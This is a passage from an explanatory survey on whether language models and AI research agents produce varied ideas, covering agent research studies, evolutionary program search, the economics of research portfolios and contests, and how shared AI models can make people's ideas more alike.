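Variety can mislead, as an example in the paper shows. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model named six different books, but it favored titles containing "night", such as *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Several of these books also fit the question less well.

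Quality is easier to protect on problems whose answers a program can check. Training on such problems makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but often less likely to find a solution in many attempts, because it stops using correct methods that it used to try. *EliteReplay* (2026) collects varied correct solutions from the model before this training and uses them to preserve those methods. The trained model retained most of its original strategies. But the collection starts from what the original model can produce, so a method that it never tries will still be missing.

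## Do AI research agents do better when they explore more varied ideas?

Most experiments on model-generated ideas only count or rate the ideas. An *AI research agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it propose an idea, write and run code to test it, read the results and decide what to try next. Researchers can therefore check whether agents that explore more varied ideas also get better results.

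### Ratings before and after the work

Carrying out an idea can considerably change people's opinion of it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each about language model research, all of which experts had already rated. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours turning their idea into a short paper, and 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether a human or the agent had proposed the idea.

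| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas were initially rated higher than the human ideas on every measure, but they ended up rated lower. Their scores fell significantly more, although the final gap could be due to chance. In most cases, the early ratings only weakly predicted the later ones. Si and colleagues used a model that is now old, and they didn't examine variety. But their results are a reason to distrust any study of varied ideas that relies on ratings of proposals, since a varied set of appealing proposals may contain few that work.

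### How varied are agents' research ideas?

An earlier study by the same team, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), had the agent write 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Removing every idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8 left only 200. If every idea had been equally likely, the capture-recapture formula, which is used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, would also put the total number of distinct ideas at about 200, so further sampling would have found almost nothing new.

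More recent agents search the literature and criticise their own proposals, but their ideas still cluster. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five models. Each agent started from five published papers. The prompts asked for novelty, and one asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

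Two agent ideas in the same area were on average 0.554 apart, measured as 1 minus their embedding similarity. Human papers were 0.599 apart, so the agents' ideas were 7.5 percent less spread out. The gap appeared in all 12 scientific fields except mathematics. It is much smaller than the gap between GPT-4's product ideas and the students', and some of it may come from uniform wording. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the largest, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range.

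The agents also stayed closer to the papers they started from. The average distance between their ideas and those starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. This comparison is less fair, because a paper may cite another in passing and be about something different.

Agents seem to stay close to existing work partly because they build ideas out of the papers they have read. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found that 78.4 percent of agents' ideas combined elements of their reference papers. In a manual check of 20 ideas, 17 did so, while the corresponding human ideas did not. Ideas formed this way can still be excellent.

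*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the literature and still follow a few templates. Screeners who judge ideas one at a time will miss this clustering.

### Agents in machine-learning competitions

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025), a study from Meta, tested whether the variety of an agent's ideas affects its results. The researchers analysed 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench tasks by agents built on six language models. MLE-bench is a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle in which an agent has to train a model that makes accurate predictions. An agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

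Each agent begins with up to five ideas, then debugs and improves them. The researchers recorded which architecture, or type of model, each idea would train, such as decision trees or a neural network for images. If a share *pᵢ* of the ideas uses architecture *i*, their diversity is the *Shannon entropy*

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Entropy is 0 bits when every idea uses the same architecture, 1 bit when the ideas are split evenly between two, and 3 bits when they are split evenly among eight. In general, an entropy of *H* bits is equivalent to an even split among 2^*H* architectures.

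Agents with more varied ideas, as measured by entropy, won more medals. The three stronger language models used 3.5 different architectures on average in their first five ideas, and the three weaker ones used 2.8. But a stronger model probably knows more architectures and also writes better code, so this correlation is weak evidence that variety itself helps agents win medals.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They prompted the ordinary agents to propose different ideas, starting with a simple one and moving to more complex ones. For the low-diversity agents, they removed both instructions and asked for similar ideas. The low-diversity agents used at most two architectures in 70 percent of competitions, compared with 40 percent for the ordinary agents.

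Low-diversity agents won medals in a smaller share of attempts than ordinary agents, by 6.9 percentage points with one search strategy and 8.4 with another. The share of attempts with any valid entry fell from 98 percent to 92 and 90 percent. Two competitions, which involved converting written English and Russian into the words a person would say, accounted for most of the drop in valid entries and about half of the drop in medals. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try.

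Trying different architectures protects an agent against being unable to build one of them, just as a drug company is safer when its drugs don't all block the same protein. Suppose an agent has a 70 percent chance of being able to build any given architecture, and every attempt fails if it can't. Five ideas that share one architecture give a 70 percent chance of a valid entry. Two independent architectures raise that to 91 percent, and five raise it to 99.8 percent. Most of the gain comes from the second architecture, and the gain shrinks as agents become better programmers. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to still help better programmers find better solutions, but they couldn't test this separately.

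Without the two language competitions, the medal rate fell by only about 4 points, which is small enough that chance could explain much of it. The low-diversity agents also lost the advice to start simple, and a simple first idea is a useful fallback. The experiment is convincing evidence that making agents repeat themselves does harm, but it didn't test whether making them more varied than usual would help. When the researchers varied the temperature instead of the instructions, the medal rate didn't change.

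### Nine agents on one research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic reported stronger evidence for different starting points. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem from AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the *performance gap recovered*,

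(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy),

where the best possible accuracy is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the best possible accuracy is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the score is 0.75.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23 on a task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same task in parallel, sharing their findings and code. Each received a different, deliberately vague direction. For example, one prompt suggested tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another suggested giving some training examples more weight. After five days and about $18,000,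 the agents had reached 0.97.

A second team of nine agents, working without separate directions, improved more slowly and finished with a score a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score. To track variety, Wen and colleagues had a model sort each idea into one of eleven families of methods and calculated the entropy across the agents over time. The directed agents stayed spread out across the families, while the undirected agents soon concentrated on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

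Exploring several directions helped here because nobody could tell beforehand which would work. Several succeeded even though the researchers had expected them to fail, and five of the methods the agents discovered had scores ranging from 0.62 to 0.93. With such a wide range, a team that spends all its time on one family of methods can easily miss the best result.

However, there was only one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team read one another's findings, so they aren't nine independent tests. The directions also contained some human knowledge about where to look, which may have helped apart from any effect on variety. And the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the top score is probably somewhat inflated.

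The winning methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it made no significant difference.

The directions apparently had to be vague. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents given these ideas did much worse. The pool was skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice. An agent with only a general direction could drop a bad idea early and try a related one.

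### When starting from human ideas made no difference

A larger Anthropic study from August 2026 found no benefit from giving agents starting ideas from humans. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that correct faults in small language models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers).

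The researchers scored each method on several tests. For each test, they calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 81 percent of the gap on one test and 1 percent on another gets √(0.81 × 0.01), or 9 percent, while one that closes 41 percent on both gets 41 percent.

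The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the faults. In each of 30 runs, all five agents started from the same human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both kinds of team did about equally well. Both read the same published research first, so the comparison tests only whether it matters if a person or the agents set the first direction. It provides little evidence about variety, since all the agents in a team given a human idea started from the same one.

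A smaller experiment on jailbreaks tested variety directly by comparing three kinds of team, with seven runs of each: teams given no human idea, teams whose five agents all got the same one, and teams whose five agents each got a different one. Teams without human ideas finished highest on average, but the differences could have been due to chance.

The different ideas widened the search only briefly. Chen and colleagues sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured their variety by calculating the entropy of each group of eleven successive methods. Entropy began at 1.9 bits for teams with five different ideas and 1.5 bits for teams with a shared idea, equivalent to 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or about 1.3 families.

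The agents often converged on similar methods elsewhere in the study too. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same published technique, and scores still rose. Across the ten faults, how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did.

In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that a model judged sufficiently surprising. This raised the best score for sycophancy from 23 to 34 percent, but the score for power seeking, in which a model takes harmful actions to gain an advantage, stayed at 41 percent. In separate simulated conversations, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was less safe. Because there was only one run for each fault, these results mainly suggest that agents can sometimes find better methods than their usual ones.

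### What could reconcile the two experiments

Variety may have helped more on some tasks than on others. In the April experiment, the undirected agents settled on methods that did clearly worse than the directed team's best. In August, the agents worked on faults with a large published literature, so the methods they settled on may already have been good. They could also change methods, as they did on jailbreaks, where they switched from training on good examples to training on comparisons between good and bad answers once that scored better.

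Converging on one family of methods does little damage if agents soon find out that another is better. They could do so in both experiments because every method received an automatic score. In a field where checks are slow or unreliable, a team that starts with the wrong family could stay with it much longer.

The April agents also started with only vague directions, while the August agents received a complete written proposal and had to implement it before trying anything else. These proposals were weak compared with the agents' own methods. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed about 10 percent of the gap, while the best method in the agents' main run closed 67 percent. The August agents also used a newer model and began with a survey of published methods, so they may have needed less guidance. Neither study varied the model to test this.

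Shared forums and long runs can't explain the disagreement by themselves. A forum lets agents copy whichever method is leading, and a long run gives them time to move away from their starting points. But the April agents also shared their findings, and worked for about 89 hours each, against at most 48 in August. A forum may also help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one run on sycophancy, the score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, although repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that.

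Chance may account for part of the difference, since the April result rests on one team of each kind and the August jailbreak experiment on seven. The August result is therefore more reliable, and it is good evidence that giving agents different ideas at the start doesn't guarantee lasting variety. But none of the teams had lasting variety, so the experiment is weak evidence about what such variety would achieve.

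### Keeping a varied population of programs

Some systems maintain variety throughout a search instead of relying on different starting points. In *evolutionary program search*, a language model repeatedly modifies programs, and an automatic test decides which ones are worth keeping. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the loop that such systems share:

1. The system stores a population of programs with their scores.
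2. It selects one or more of them as parents.
3. A language model edits a parent, or combines ideas from several parents, to write a new program.
4. The system runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the population.

If the system always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, it would get stuck on a local peak, like the designer who keeps only improvements. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, avoids this in two ways. One is to divide the population into *islands* that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange good programs. An early success on one island then can't immediately take over the others, much as March's simulated organisation kept useful disagreement for longer when its members came to agree slowly.

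The other is a grid that sorts programs by what they do. According to *GAE* (2026), OpenEvolve keeps the best program in each cell, so a new program competes only with the one already in its cell. If electric cars had their own cell, the clumsy conversion in the earlier example would survive there until someone added the right chassis, even though it scores below the petrol car. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve also shows the language model a few programs from the grid alongside the parent it is editing, so the model can use ideas from programs unlike the parent.

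*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. The language model edited programs that propose codes for lattices (grids of qubits) of any size. The search used four to six islands and moved programs between them every 12 to 25 rounds. OpenEvolve sorted programs into a grid by how many lattices they found useful codes for and how many such codes they found in total. A program that found many codes for one lattice therefore didn't have to compete with one that found a few for each of several lattices.

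Such a grid preserves only the differences its designer chose to measure, and it can't add variety that the language model never produces. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) warns that models may steer programs towards structures common in their training text, which would narrow the search even without an explicit limit.

Some researchers doubt that agents need these mechanisms. *The Little Scientist* (2026) argues that an agent can get variety by testing different hypotheses, without separate populations. Wen and colleagues object that evolutionary search selects ideas only by their scores. If training fails because of a badly chosen setting, the search may discard a good idea, while an agent that reads the training records could correct the setting and try again.

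### When agents learn from their results

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared evolutionary search with generating many ideas and keeping the best. One task was to train a small language model as well as possible in a fixed time. In each round of the search, some prompts asked GPT-5 to improve on earlier successes and others asked for something completely different. The share asking for something different started at half and then fell.

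With 80 ideas per round, the search and the simpler method performed about equally well in the first round, and the search was clearly ahead from the second round on. The search could also learn from earlier results, so its lead can't all be due to variety.

Exploring widely wasn't always the best strategy. On a second task, improving a method for training a model in mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a good approach early and spent much of its effort adjusting the settings. It reached an accuracy of 69.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which proposed new algorithms almost every time. On the first task, Opus did best by combining several changes and was still improving in the ninth round.

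Si and colleagues also used the results to train a model to propose better ideas. The average result improved, but the best did not. On the first task, the number of ideas that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. Complicated ideas failed to run more often and then received no reward, so the model learned to prefer safe ones. The researchers tried adding a penalty for similar ideas, but saw no clear gain in the first rounds and stopped the test early.

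## Do competing searchers spread out enough?

A firm that runs several approaches at once can choose them together and drop any that repeats another. Rival firms, scientists and writers choose separately, so they can leave good approaches untried even when each makes the best choice for itself.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms are working on a problem whose solution is worth 100. Approach A has a 60 percent chance of working and approach B has a 40 percent chance, independently of A. Each firm can try only one approach. If both choose the same one, they succeed or fail together. If both firms succeed, they split the 100 equally.

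| | Firm 1 expects | Firm 2 expects | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Firm 1 chooses A, firm 2 chooses B | 48 | 28 | 76 |
| Both choose B | 20 | 20 | 40 |

Each firm does better with A whatever the other does, so both choose A. If one chose B instead, the chance of a solution would rise from 60 to 76 percent. But the firm that moved to B would lose 2 while its rival gained 18, and it has no reason to count the rival's gain. A single owner of both firms would put one on A and the other on B. Two separate firms would do the same if they could agree that the one staying with A would pay the other between 2 and 18 to move.

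The result depends on the odds and on the number of firms. If B had a 45 percent chance, a firm that moved to it would expect 31.5, so one of them would move. One would also move if a third firm joined them on A at the original odds, because each would expect 20 by staying and 24 by moving to B. Competition can therefore lead firms to try different approaches once the favourite is crowded enough.

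### Too similar, and sometimes too risky

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) extends this argument to a range of possible projects. In its model, two research teams each pick a project, represented by a point on a line. The closer the two points, the more correlated the results. Projects far from the middle cost more because they are more unusual. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward.

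A team has some reason to avoid its rival, since it is rewarded for success only if the rival doesn't do better. But moving away also makes it more likely that the rival succeeds when the team fails. Because the team doesn't share in that benefit to society, both teams stay too close to the middle. Dasgupta and Maskin reached the same conclusion for research that either succeeds or fails, even when the winner doesn't capture the full benefit to society.

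Not every duplicated discovery is a waste, because even in a well-chosen set of projects, two will sometimes make the same discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton documented many cases of scientists independently making the same discovery, which he called "multiples". The question is whether multiples happen too often on average. Historians rarely record failures, so the known cases probably understate how often teams repeat each other's work.

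Competition can have the opposite effect on spread in quality. Dasgupta and Maskin give an example in which one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. The other team can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. The wider range raises the expected value of the better result by 0.22, but it raises the second team's own expected reward by 0.28, partly at its rival's expense. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, the team would still choose it, and society would lose. Rivals may therefore choose projects that are too alike in concept and too variable in quality, though the excess variability arises only if very good outcomes are not too rare.

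Too many rivals can also enter. If A were the only approach in the game above and entry cost 25, a second firm would enter because it would expect to receive 30, even though it would not raise the chance of a solution. Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983) is an earlier treatment of this kind of waste.

These results are about models, and Dasgupta and Maskin offer no data on real laboratories. Their closing remark that academics work on projects that are "far too similar" goes further than their proof, which covers only two identical teams.

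### Crowding into the same problems

Researchers also choose which problem to work on. Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth 100 or one worth 70, and each has an independent 40 percent chance of solving whichever they choose. If both take the more valuable problem, they solve it 64 percent of the time and expect 32 each. If they split up, their combined average rises from 64 to 68, but the researcher with the lesser problem expects only 28, so both choose the more valuable one.

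Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model many researchers working on many problems. They find that competition draws too many researchers into "hot" areas, those with the highest expected return per researcher. These areas may not contain the most important problems, because easy problems can also offer a high return.

Time makes the crowding worse because a valuable problem that nobody solves this year is still there next year. Society therefore loses less by leaving it for a while than a competing researcher does. In another of their examples, two researchers have two periods to work on problems worth 3 and 1. Starting on different problems is worth about 2.55 in total, compared with 2.50 for starting together on the better one, but rivals would start together.

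That difference is small, but others can be larger. Hopenhayn and Squintani studied a common model of research races in which researchers can't move to a new problem after a discovery. They calculated that the best allocation of researchers could be worth up to about 20 percent more than the competitive one. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it depends on an assumed distribution of problem values. They also argue that patents can't correct the distortion, because a patent rewards whoever solves a problem but gives nobody control over an unsolved one.

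Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, reached a similar conclusion about patents and prizes. In their model, firms race towards easy but less valuable projects. A policy to fix this would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, which are hard for governments to observe.

Rivals may also repeat one another's failures. Akcigit and Liu (2013) point out in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that a firm benefits when its competitors work in the wrong direction, so it does not reveal the dead ends it finds. Several firms can then spend money on an approach that one of them already knows will fail.

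Not every model predicts too little variety. According to *The road not taken*, more intense competition increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* finds that firms may even diversify too much if they can block rivals by getting to a line of research first. The theory gives us good reasons to expect crowding when rivals share a reward and ignore each other's gains, but we can't use it to determine how crowded a particular industry is.

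### How many people should enter a contest?

Sponsors of innovation contests offer a prize for the best solution and decide how many people to admit. Each new contestant lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which may make them try less hard. But each one also adds another attempt, which could turn out to be the best. Economists who focused on effort generally advised sponsors to restrict entry, and in some models the ideal number of contestants was two.

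The best-of-*N* formula suggests that whether a larger contest produces a better winner depends on the problem. Going from 10 to 20 entries raises the expected quality of the best one by about a third of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10, the larger contest gives a better winner unless weaker effort lowers the average entry by more than 3.3 points. If everyone knows how to solve the problem and the standard deviation is only 2, a drop of 0.7 points cancels the gain.

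Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) tested this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete. TopCoder divided the entrants in each event into virtual rooms of up to 20 people and gave every room the same three problems. Contestants had 75 minutes and competed mainly against others in their room, and automatic tests scored their solutions. Room sizes varied, partly because some registrants didn't show up. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, adjusting for the programmers' past ratings.

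Each additional rival lowered a room's average score by about 5 points. The overall average was 283, so five more rivals would lower a room's average by roughly 9 percent. Scores fell across the whole distribution, but the winning score fell less than the others.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers counted how many of 16 areas of knowledge, such as geometry or graph theory, each problem drew on. Problems from a single area usually had a standard method. In one, contestants had to calculate how many playing cards a person must stack to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined three areas. Of the 338 programmers who opened it, only 47 produced a program that passed the tests, and one contestant wrote that "almost everybody solved it differently".

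Adding rivals improved the winning score on the more uncertain problems, where the benefit of extra entries outweighed the loss of effort. Rivals also discouraged contestants less on these problems. On the less uncertain problems, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of extra entries.

This is strong evidence that both effects are real, because chance played a large part in room sizes. But 99 percent of rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study is little help in deciding whether to admit two contestants or five thousand. It also measured scores rather than how much the solutions differed. If all the new entrants used the same method, their entries would be correlated and admitting them would help less.

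### When rivals share an AI model

People who draw ideas from the same language model may produce correlated entries without knowing it. *Crowding* is the overlap that results when many people use the same source. A writer who gets a better plot from a model enjoys the whole benefit, but other writers bear part of the harm from plots becoming more alike. Deng and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the commons".

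In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from AI improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more similar to one another. Later experiments have supported the finding about similarity more consistently than the one about individual improvement. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and cites several studies in which people who worked with AI produced a narrower range of ideas, but reports mixed results for individual creativity.

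Whether it makes sense to use the model can therefore depend on how many others do. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, turned this into a game. They first measure the average overlap between two ideas from a model and between two ideas from unaided people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *excess overlap*, Δ, is the model's figure minus the human one, or zero if the model's ideas overlap less. If *X* other people use the model, the cost to each user is

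γ(1 − e^(−*X*Δ)),

where γ is the value of having a distinctive idea. The term e^(−*X*Δ) is the approximate chance of avoiding all *X* potential clashes. The cost rises quickly at first and then levels off at γ, because an idea that many people already share has little distinctiveness left to lose.

Suppose γ is 1, Δ is 0.02 and the model improves each user's work by 0.3. With 17 other users, each user loses 0.288, so they still gain slightly from using the model. With 18 others, each would lose 0.302, which is more than the model adds. If people keep joining as long as they gain from it, there will be 18 users, who together gain only 0.21. The total gain would be highest with nine users, at 1.37. Each additional user after the ninth reduces the others' gains by more than they gain themselves.

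### Measuring the overlap

Azad and Baten estimated Δ for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three tasks. They compared the models' answers with 87 very short stories, 3,047 unusual uses for five everyday objects, and 659 advertising slogans for a new smartphone, all written by people. Each model answered each prompt 50 times, in separate requests, and they used embeddings to measure how much the answers overlapped. They also calculated each model's diversity relative to people's, where 1 means equally diverse.

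To see whether personas would help, the researchers had the models answer as people with 32 personality profiles, each combining five traits, such as being outgoing or reserved.

| Task | Model | Excess overlap, Δ | Relative diversity | Relative diversity with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-5.4 | 0.186 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Stories | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.151 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
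| Unusual uses | GPT-5.4 | 0.190 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Unusual uses | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.275 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Unusual uses | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.142 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Slogans | GPT-5.4 | 0.331 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| Slogans | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.132 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Slogans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.136 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

All the models were less diverse than people on every task, and their excess overlap was 7 to 17 times the 0.02 in the example. With a benefit of 0.3, using any of these models would be worthwhile only if at most one or two other people did. With ten other users, the benefit would have to reach 73 to 96 percent of the value of distinctiveness.

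Personas helped in eight of the nine cases. The largest gain was for GPT-5.4's slogans, where Δ fell from 0.331 to about 0.03. At a benefit of 0.3, this means the model is still worth using when about eleven other people use it, up from one. Higher temperatures also reduced the overlap. Crowding therefore depends on both the model and how people use it.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula treats every other user as a separate chance of a clash. This works well if a model picks evenly from 50 ideas, so that any two users have a 2 percent chance of getting the same one. But suppose a model gives one stock answer in 14 percent of sessions and a unique idea otherwise, and people never repeat one another. Two users again match about 2 percent of the time. With 100 other users, the formula gives an 86 percent chance of a clash, but the true chance is 14 percent, because only users who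 get the stock answer can clash. At a benefit of 0.3, using this model would be worthwhile no matter how many people used it.

The formula also wrongly equates extra similarity between texts with the probability of a clash. On Azad and Baten's scale, the human slogans had an average overlap of 0.60, even though 650 of the 659 were unique. So a model whose average is 0.13 higher doesn't necessarily give 13 percent more users a redundant slogan.

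For the unusual uses, the researchers also counted how often two answers named the same use, which is an actual probability. By this measure, relative diversity was much closer to the human level, at 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.72 for Claude and 0.94 for Gemini. Claude's 0.72 still implies that two of its ideas for the same object named the same use at least 28 percent of the time.

Azad and Baten chose the exponential form for convenience, and argue that any penalty that rises with overlap and the number of users would make a narrow model less attractive as more people adopt it. They didn't measure how much users benefit or how much they value distinctiveness. They also studied text straight from the models. Real users write their own prompts, reject suggestions and edit what they keep, all of which could reduce the overlap. The measurements are useful for comparing models and prompts before release,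 but the cut-off of one or two users is not a realistic forecast.

### AI and the range of scientific topics

Deng and colleagues cite a much larger study, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which Hao and co-authors analyzed more than 41 million research papers. They found that scientists who used AI tools were more productive, while the range of topics across the scientific community became narrower. Doshi and Hauser found the same pattern of individual gain and collective narrowing with stories.

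The evidence for a causal effect is weaker than in an experiment, because scientists choose whether to use AI. Those who adopt it may already have been more productive or better funded. Their choice of topic may also have led them to use AI. AI is most useful in fields with plenty of data, which might have attracted more researchers anyway. Comparing the same scientists before and after they adopted AI would account for lasting differences between people, but not for scientists who took up AI because they had moved to a popular topic.

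If AI did narrow the range of topics, scientists may have converged because the tools work well on the same few problems, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's hot areas, rather than because models keep suggesting the same ideas. Many scientists use AI to classify images or predict the shapes of proteins, not to suggest what to study. Varied personas would not stop these scientists from converging on the problems that suit the tools.

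### When AI ideas make people's ideas more varied

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that AI can also have the opposite effect. More than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries suggested creative uses for a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle and a pair of trousers. Each person answered once for each object, under a different condition each time, after seeing examples of other ideas. In one condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the others, a few or many came from ChatGPT. Each answer then became an example for later participants in the same condition, so the researchers could watch how the ideas changed over time.

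When the examples included many AI ideas, people's answers differed more from one another, and this variety grew faster, but the individual answers were no more creative. Seeing only a few AI ideas had no clear effect.

This result may differ from the others because of what the AI condition was compared with. Participants in the condition without AI saw only earlier participants' answers from that condition, which can lead to fixation. ChatGPT's ideas came from outside and may have interrupted that process. Participants also had to write their own answer and were not told to use the examples, whereas someone who asks a model for a story can accept what it suggests.

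Caution is warranted because the researchers used ChatGPT-3.5, measured diversity with embeddings and had another model score creativity. They also recruited many volunteers through groups for creative professionals and technology enthusiasts, who may respond to examples differently from other people. But the experiment shows that exposure to AI ideas doesn't inevitably make people think alike. A firm may get a more varied list of ideas by adding a model's suggestions to those its staff have already written, even if the same model would produce a less varied list on its own.
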